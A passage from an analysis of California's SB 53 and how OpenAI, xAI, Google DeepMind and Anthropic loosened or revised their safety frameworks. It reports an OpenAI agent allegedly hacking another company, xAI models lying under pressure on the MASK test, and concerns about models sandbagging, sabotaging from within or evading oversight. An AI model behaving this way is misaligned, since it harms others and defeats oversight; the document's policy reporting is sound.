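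The company could instead read its promise narrowly, arguing that "new model" means one trained from scratch and that this release is an upgrade. The Attorney General would then have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own document. The first public allegation of a breach, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, involved a similar dispute about wording.

Amending the framework is safer for the company. It can delete the four-week promise, publish the new version and explain that the tests took too long. The act allows this even if the company openly says that it was responding to pressure from a rival. The company may not give a materially false reason, because the act bans misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But if it had several motives, the state would struggle to prove that the published one was false.

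A company can also abandon a commitment up to 30 days before it has to publish the change. It could adopt the amendment on 1 March, release the model on 8 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The act does not require a company to publish a new framework before adopting it. The Attorney General might argue that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the 30-day allowance would then have little purpose. The transparency report provides some protection, since it is due by 8 March and must not mislead readers about how the company followed its framework. No such public report is required for a change that affects only internal models.

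A company that planned ahead would have avoided the problem by promising outside testing only "where appropriate". It could then release the model after one week, or with no outside testing, and still comply, because on outside testing the act requires only that a company describe its approach to using third parties.

### The fine and the larger costs

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune in December. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about ten and a half minutes. If testing for four weeks instead of one cost OpenAI 1% of its revenue over the three extra weeks, it would lose about $29 million. It would therefore save money by breaking a promise to test for four weeks and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

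The cap applies to each violation, so fines can add up. But the act does not explain how to count violations, and a court might treat one early release as a single breach. The business groups that opposed the bill thought even $1 million was excessive for what might be a "paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on existential risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message, and that companies would have no reason to comply without a financial penalty.

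A small fine can still matter if it comes with a public finding that the company broke the law. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that violations may also damage companies' goodwill among people who use AI. Business customers and prospective employees might react too.

SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a company that breaches its framework may face a penalty much larger than $1 million. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used some of these remedies to sue OpenAI after one of its AI agents hacked another company. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Bonta also calls the company's promises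 about safety and security deceptive. A company that published a specific framework and then ignored it could face the same kind of claim.

### What legislators removed

Earlier drafts would have made it harder for companies to write vague frameworks or break them unnoticed.

| | Earlier drafts | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
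| Detail in frameworks | Company describes its procedures "in specific detail" | Company describes how it "approaches" each topic |
| Capability thresholds | Company states what it will do if a model reaches each one | Company describes its approach to applying safeguards |
| Model reaches a threshold for the first time | Company reports it to the Attorney General | No separate report |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Company publishes them | Company sends confidential summaries to the state |

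Under the July amendments, an auditor would have checked a company's compliance and also judged whether its safety document was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its practices. A promise to test "where appropriate" might have been judged too vague. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that few qualified AI auditors existed, and proposed the 2030 start date to give the auditing industry time to grow. Because the audits would not have begun until then, deleting the requirement did not change how the law worked in 2026, although the looser wording on frameworks did.

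The San Francisco Public Press traced the changes to two rounds of amendments, on 29 August and 5 September 2025. Wiener's spokesperson said they came from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who had asked for particular edits. The Assembly passed the final version 57–7 and the Senate 29–8. Newsom later said the law "does a little, not enough", as quoted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

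### Why supporters wanted a flexible law

Some supporters, including Dean Ball, saw the lack of prescribed safeguards as an advantage. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic contrasted disclosure with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the fullest version of this defence. Ball was one of its advisers and has since joined OpenAI. The report starts from the problem that legislators who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, calls this approach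 "evidence-generating policy".

This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but informing legislators is a different goal from keeping companies to their promises. If a company openly drops a safeguard and explains that its rivals made it too expensive, legislators learn something useful, but it will take another law to bring the safeguard back.

The evidence also has to be reliable. Ziosi and her co-authors describe an approach in which government bodies can verify what companies claim, while ARI complains that SB 53 provides no systematic way to do so. ARI's account is closer to the text of the act, which requires no audits or inspections. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It also treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. Requiring more detail could make vague promises less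 useful to companies without dictating their safeguards.

### Enforcement by late 2026

California appears not to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Its main action against a frontier developer is the lawsuit Bonta filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a case under state law against unfair and unlawful business practices, and Boone reports that it also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the hack behind the lawsuit, and Wiener called that a mistake.

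The investigation shows how hard it can be to get information from a developer. Bonta announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been transparent, had worked constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled. But if the state struggles to get information about incidents it already knows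 of, secret breaches of a framework will probably be even harder to detect.

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. Before SB 53 passed, legislative analysts expected any extra enforcement staff to cost at least a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny sum compared with the resources of the companies that staff would investigate.

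The first official figures on how the act is working are not due until 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will be anonymised, so they may show how often people raise concerns without revealing which developers are involved. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have already introduced a stronger bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

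## OpenAI and xAI in 2025, before California's law took effect

OpenAI and xAI loosened safety commitments in 2025, when no American law required them to have any. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April and announced most of the changes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its first full framework in August, three months late. A week later it released a model that exceeded one of the framework's two numerical limits.

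The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, before xAI exceeded its own limit. But the European Commission could not enforce them, including by issuing fines, until August 2026.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a version from 2023, includes a twelve-item change log. The accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives a shorter list. Neither list covers everything OpenAI loosened.

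| What OpenAI did | Did it announce this? | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Added a competitor clause | Yes | A rival's unsafe release raises the overall risk and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
| Dropped persuasion as a tracked category | Yes | Persuasion does not meet the criteria for severe harm, and other policies cover it |
| Moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research | Yes | Building such weapons takes classified knowledge and scarce materials |
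| Gave safety drills a lower priority | In the change log | Continuous adversarial testing is more durable |
| Stopped requiring tests on fine-tuned models in most cases | No | None in either list |
| Dropped a programme for finding new kinds of risk | No | None in either list |

Stelling and colleagues noticed the last of these. In the earlier version, OpenAI had promised a "dedicated workstream" for new categories of risk and admitted its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

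OpenAI's 2025 change to its rule for releasing risky models was a smaller retreat than it looked. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now release "high risk" models with suitable precautions. However, the old and new risk levels measure different things. OpenAI used to re-run its capability tests on a model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. The new High level describes what a model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI judges separately whether its safeguards are good enough. This gives the company more discretion but doesn't necessarily mean it accepts more risk.

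### The competitor clause

Under the new clause, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protections. It must first meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
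4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reasoning is partly sound. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little. But this reasoning also makes the second condition easy to meet, because any risk OpenAI adds will look small compared with the risk its rival has already created. The fourth condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would score 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4, and then to 2 if another rival released a model with safeguards that score 1.

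Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, "really governs their decisions". The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivals to affect its standards, but adding it did not lower any safeguard at the time. OpenAI's reasons for the other announced changes did not involve rivals.

Other developers have similar provisions, and some are looser. The second version of Anthropic's policy also covered rivals that were about to pass a capability threshold, whereas OpenAI's clause covers only rivals that have already passed one. But Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. Meta includes the comparison with rivals in its threshold, which a model reaches only if it "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model that only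 matched a rival's dangerous abilities might never reach it.

Stelling and colleagues warn that under such provisions, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. They also cite the opposing argument of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. A legal minimum for everyone, which SB 53 does not set, would reduce this conflict because the baseline would no longer depend on the least careful company.

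SB 53 would not have stopped OpenAI from adding the clause, since the company published and explained it on the same day. But if OpenAI ever used the clause, it would break the law if it cut its safeguards without acknowledging the change or cut them below its rival's level. The clause's four conditions, voluntary in April 2025, have been enforceable since January 2026.

### Persuasion and fine-tuned models

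OpenAI's safety framework tracks certain categories of risk, which the company measures and prepares safeguards for before each major release. Until April 2025 these included persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for instance to swing an election. OpenAI now limits the framework to risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It wrote that persuasion does not fit its criteria, and that it would handle the risk by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse.

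Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". An AI safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. That difficulty is a good reason not to rely on pre-release tests, but a weaker reason to drop the category, because a company can also track a risk after release.

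SB 53 would have made no difference here because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include political manipulation. For the risks it does cover, however, the law's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of thousands.

The change to OpenAI's commitment on fine-tuning was less visible. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, and a determined user may be able to use it to remove a model's refusals or improve a dangerous skill. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to test copies of its models that it had fine-tuned for specific kinds of misuse. It now promises to test a version that rarely refuses, and mentions fine-tuning only as something it would do if it planned to release the model's weights. If OpenAI fine-tunes an older model that is below the High level, the resulting model ordinarily needs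 no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant jump in capability.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change within a day. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" and complained that it had left this change off its list. The change log does omit it. OpenAI failed to point out the change but did not hide it, since anyone could compare the two versions. Goldman and Kahn report that Adler was still glad to see the update, which he said "wasn't strictly required".

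Under SB 53, a cut in testing would probably count as a material modification, so OpenAI would have had to give a reason for it, though one sentence might have been enough.

OpenAI also strengthened parts of the framework. It made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category and began watching for models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their safeguards. It also introduced Safeguards Reports, in which staff must explain how each serious harm could occur, which protections address it and how well they work. An internal group of safety leaders reviews these reports before a release. The revision left OpenAI's public promises more detailed in several areas and weaker in others.

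The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. SB 53 would not have settled that argument, but under the law, the need for a report would have depended on whether OpenAI had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train the model.

### xAI's missing framework

xAI had promised at Seoul to publish a framework before the summit in France in February 2025. That month it released only a draft *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025), which applied to future models "not currently in development". Many of its limits consisted of the placeholder "X%" followed by an example. xAI wrote that it planned to publish an updated version within three months.

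xAI missed that deadline, as the TechCrunch article *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported in May. In July it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, although it had also promised at Seoul to be transparent about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). It published a framework and its first model card, for Grok 4, on 20 August.

SB 53 would probably have made its clearest difference in xAI's case. A draft that excluded all of xAI's current models would hardly have counted as a framework, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 more than a month after releasing the model. The state could have proved both violations from the dates alone, without arguing about what a vague promise meant.

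### A limit of 50% and a score of 71.9%

The final *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) covered current models and set two numerical conditions for releasing them. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model about the mammoths without the role, and the model has lied if it says no then but tells the tourist yes.

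AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's site tracking developers' safety practices, criticised this limit in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). It argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could behave honestly in the test, and that lying on instruction has little to do with that danger. It also argued that 50% was far too high, especially as evasive answers do not count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, had lied on 63% of the questions and answered only 14% honestly.

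The following week, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the model gave dishonest answers to 71.9% of the MASK questions. xAI published this figure without mentioning its own 50% limit.

xAI did explain why the result did not worry it. It expected people to use the model for coding and not widely as a general assistant, and the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the high rate, because it had taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

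The test scores support the claim about capabilities. The table compares them with the example limits in the February draft. The Grok 4 scores come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Example limit in February draft | Limit in August framework | Grok 4 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 15% | None | 60% | 28.7% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | None | 87% | 72.0% |
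| Errors in lab protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | None | 47% | 19.9% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | None | 43% | 22.5% |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | None | 79% | 62.1% |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 50% | 43% | 71.9% |

Grok Code Fast 1 was much less capable than Grok 4 on all five tests of dangerous skills and knowledge. The other half of the defence, about the model's purpose, is weaker because xAI wrote in the same model card that people could use the model for general chat, and that it had run nearly all of the Grok 4 tests for that reason. And as AI Lab Watch pointed out, the limit in the framework made no exception for a model's purpose or abilities.

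xAI might have had a better defence in the framework itself. There it wrote that for a particular type of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It could have argued that a coding model was such a case. It did not make this argument in the model card, and the natural reading is still that xAI broke its own rule. But a clause like this could make the rule hard to enforce.

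The table also shows that xAI kept a limit on only one of these six tests, the one that Grok 4 passed. This may be a coincidence. The draft's numbers were only examples, and it was unclear whether they applied to models without safeguards, which is how xAI measured dangerous capabilities. For biology and chemistry, the new cap on restricted answers may even be more useful, because a knowledgeable model is less dangerous if it refuses to help. For hacking, xAI set no new limit and relied on training and instructing its models to refuse.

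### Whether SB 53 would have stopped the release

xAI had already disclosed the number that revealed the breach. AI Lab Watch noticed it, and The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported it in the week Newsom signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". Publicity therefore came about a month after the release, and only because a specialist had compared two documents.

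If SB 53 had been in force and covered this model, xAI would have risked a fine. To avoid one, it could have delayed the release to train the model to lie less, or rewritten the framework to exempt coding models and published a justification. The second option would have been much easier, so xAI would more likely have changed the framework than the model.

California's law might not have covered Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI designed to be fast and efficient and trained separately on data that was mostly about coding. If training the model took too little computing to meet the law's threshold, the state might have had no case, even though xAI's own framework applied.

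Gallagher argues that developers seem to abandon commitments that conflict with a release, and Grok Code Fast 1 fits that description. But nothing in xAI's explanation shows that it was responding to a particular rival, and carelessness about a week-old document would have produced the same result.

### The 49% score for Grok 4.1

xAI's next major model, Grok 4.1, came out in November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53 but before it took effect. Its reported MASK score of 49% is easy to misread. In the model card, xAI defines both a lying rate and an honesty score, which is one minus the lying rate, and then directs readers to the wrong table. If 49% were the honesty score, the model would have lied on 51% of the questions and broken the limit.

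The correct table labels the figure "dishonesty rate". The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering lied on 49% of the questions, and the version that answers directly lied on 46%. Both rates were within the limit but higher than Grok 4's 43%.

Grok 4.1 stayed under the limit by about ten questions out of 1,000. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a second set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and reported that this reduced lying. The company may have been aiming for the limit after the bad publicity, but Grok 4 had passed before the publicity began.

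xAI's other limit turned out to be ambiguous. The filter that blocks restricted questions missed 3% of direct biology requests, which is within the limit of 1 in 20. When testers added an attack designed to get past the filter, it missed 20%. The framework does not specify which of these conditions counts, and the model itself might still have refused some of the requests that got through.

### What xAI changed once the law applied

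xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. In the new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025), it adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, added periodic internal audits, and promised to review dangers such as a model evading oversight before using it extensively inside the company. The last promise closely matches a topic that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover. This is good evidence that the law made xAI's commitments more complete. xAI kept both numerical limits, along with the clause about benefits outweighing risks.

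xAI's next version (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, gives no figures for the benchmarks, thresholds and risk tiers mentioned in its passages on loss of control and on accepting risks. SB 53 allows xAI to drop the 50% limit if it publishes a justification, but those passages don't contain one. The new version commits xAI to proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. That sounds stricter, but without a number, nobody outside the company can compare a test score with a promise, as AI Lab Watch did in 2025.

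The test has also changed. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on "MASK-Rectified" instead of the original MASK, which makes newer models harder to compare with older ones.

xAI has become more open in other respects. In August 2025, it removed a reference to testing by the UK AI Security Institute from the Grok 4 model card without changing the document's date, according to AI Lab Watch. A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) opened with a dated list of revisions, including corrected MASK results. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked xAI seventh, down from fourth.

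European rules also seem to have influenced which risks xAI covers. Its June 2026 framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, using terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had already reported tests for this risk, which overlaps with the persuasion risk that OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025. A code that names specific risks can therefore lead a company to include them in its framework, whereas SB 53 lets a company ignore risks outside the law's definition of catastrophe.

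### Weakened commitments across the industry

In the study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, the twelve frameworks' scores on 65 criteria ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, near the top, and xAI scored 16%, just below the median. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

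Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In its February draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" of an imminent catastrophe with a statement that it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted.

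Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework:

- It had named a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. It now compares progress with unspecified "historical rates".
- It had promised to update its safety arguments after further testing. It now "may" do so if it considers this necessary.
- It had named three internal councils that oversee decisions. It now refers to an "appropriate governance function".
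- It added a provision that lets it take account of how much risk a release adds compared with competitors' models.

The study has important limits. It covers only what companies wrote, so a company that broke detailed promises could still score well. The scores also depend on judgement, although several researchers reviewed them. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Two companies are too few to show that frameworks across the industry were getting weaker. The comparisons between versions focus on what the companies loosened, so they leave out improvements such as xAI's move from placeholder limits to real ones.

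Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve developers whose framework covered all four of the main risk areas the researchers looked for, including harmful manipulation.

SB 53 might have led developers to explain some of these changes. But Google DeepMind's edits were mostly small wording changes, and the law does not define when such edits amount to a material modification. A company could publish one general explanation for a new version of its framework and never mention that "will" had become "may".

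## Anthropic's separate legal framework and the end of its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company had been the law's leading corporate supporter, but the new policy dropped its best-known promise, which was to stop training or releasing models whenever it lacked the safeguards they needed. Anthropic announced the change openly, and SB 53 did not prevent it.

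### The pause commitment before 2026

Anthropic built its first RSP, published in September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 was the standard for the models of the time. ASL-3 added stronger security against theft and stronger barriers against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models. Anthropic also wrote that it would pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety procedures for their level. This commitment covered the undefined levels too, so in principle Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards that nobody had yet designed.

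Anthropic softened this in version 2.0, in October 2024. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two senior officials could approve temporary measures that were faster or simpler but gave the same assurance. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how twelve developers revised their frameworks, classes this as a weakening that Anthropic did not announce. Anthropic's changelog described the update as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Both descriptions are partly right. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model matched one that required ASL-3 security before that security was in place. But the 2024 revision had also widened the competitor clause, so the promise already depended on what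 rivals did.

Anthropic also admitted several lapses in 2024. On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these lapses, and no law required Anthropic to admit them.

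In March 2025 the company dropped another early promise, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained in the policy's changelog that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. But on its web page it described only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the dropped ASL-4 commitment that May. The publication later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the web page, did discuss the change.

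### The security change of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. Until then Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company whom a capable government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic therefore no longer had to guard against a senior engineer with deep access to its systems who decided to steal a model, as the old wording arguably required.

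Anthropic reasoned that the biological and chemical threats ASL-3 addresses involve many people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than from theft, and that few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. On the danger of AI automating AI research, it mainly worried that models would sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal them.

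This is a reasonable argument about which risks matter most. But Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting that standard. Under SB 53, the change would probably have counted as material and required a justification, which Anthropic had already published.

### A separate document for SB 53

In December 2025, Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) as its framework under SB 53, though it could have submitted the RSP, which it kept voluntary. xAI revised its existing framework to fit the law.

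| | RSP | FCF |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Anthropic must comply with it under SB 53 |
| Main risks, as of July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Publishing changes | By the date they take effect | Within 30 days of a material update, with justifications and a changelog |
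| Earlier versions | Available on Anthropic's website | Withdrawn |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company keeps the two documents separate so that the RSP can focus on the gravest risks instead of expanding to cover every legal obligation. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, a much higher bar than SB 53's. Anthropic also uses the FCF to comply with other regulations. It did not list harmful manipulation among the FCF's risks when it introduced the framework, but the description it published on its Transparency Hub in July 2026 includes it (Anthropic, 2026). The EU's code of practice probably explains the addition, as it seems to for xAI.

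The Midas Project, a watchdog group, sees the split as a way to minimise legal commitments. Writing for the group, Gallagher calls the FCF "significantly thinner" than the RSP and claims the FCF defines risk tiers but attaches "no binding mitigations" to them.

The claim goes too far if "binding" means legally enforceable, because SB 53 requires Anthropic to comply with whatever practices it describes in the FCF. It is more convincing if "binding" means specific enough to hold the company to a particular safeguard. In December, Anthropic wrote only that the FCF lays out its tiers and "explains our approach to mitigations", which is close to the minimum SB 53 requires.

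Anthropic's commitment to test its security, for example, is now legally enforceable but has lost most of its detail. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic planned to audit its security programme and expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample checks of whether its controls worked, and broad tests by "industry-renowned" experts. It dropped this passage from version 3.0. The second version of the FCF, quoted by Zhu, contains a shorter commitment to have security controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California could now sue if Anthropic never tested its controls, but it would struggle to prove that a particular test was too narrow or came too late, because the company no longer specifies what the tests must cover.

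That passage concerns security in general, so it does not establish what Anthropic promises at each risk tier. Gallagher was also writing about an early version of the FCF. According to Zhu, the changelog lists revisions on 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the portal where it publishes the FCF. Readers can see the changes the company reports but cannot check them against the old wording. SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to keep old versions of its framework online.

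### What version 3.0 changed

| | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Removed | Pausing training until the required security is in place |
| Removed | Deleting a model's weights in some circumstances |
| Removed | Keeping a list of further capabilities that might need safeguards above ASL-2 |
| Kept | ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" |
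| Kept | A Responsible Scaling Officer and channels for staff to report violations |
| Added | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals |
| Added | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Added | External review of some Risk Reports |

The company also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could steal or misuse the model. It thinks this would probably require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It acknowledges that it is promising less than it believes safety requires.

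Anthropic describes the goals for improving safeguards in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its own progress in public and to try not to lower goals just because it cannot reach them. Some early goals were easy to reach. By 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out.

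Risk Reports are more demanding than ordinary system cards. Anthropic must assess how its models' abilities, potential harms and safeguards fit together, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also report when its practices have departed from an earlier report. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major part of the defense, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report.

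Outside review was mandatory only if a report both covered a "highly capable" model and left out information an expert would need to judge the risk. "Highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a report meets these conditions, and in February they thought no current model required a review.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

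Version 3.0 still includes some commitments to hold back a model, but they apply only to highly capable models and depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
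| At least one such rival cannot make that argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The old competitor clause let Anthropic depart from its safeguards only if it found that a rival was going ahead without comparable ones. Now Anthropic may proceed unless it finds that it has a clear lead or that all its relevant rivals are careful. The change matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to wait and now leaves Anthropic free to continue.

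The promise to match careful rivals resembles the strategy in the repeated game described earlier, in which each company keeps its safeguards as long as the other does. It would work well in an industry with two cautious developers, but in an industry with five developers, a single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise. A transparency law could make the promise more useful by giving Anthropic better evidence about its rivals, but that evidence might equally show that one of them has weak safeguards.

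### How much of the rewrite Anthropic explained

Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, with a long explanation of why it had ended its pause commitment. The main change was therefore obvious to readers, but many smaller ones were harder to find.

Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. A change was material if it affected what a commitment covers, when it applies, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the company must disclose or what follows from a test result. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved commitments in 56 cases, strengthened them in four and added new ones in 26. In its explanation, Anthropic clearly identified 28 of the changes, mentioned only the general subject of another 31 and did not identify the other 27 at all. For example, it never mentioned that it had stopped keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

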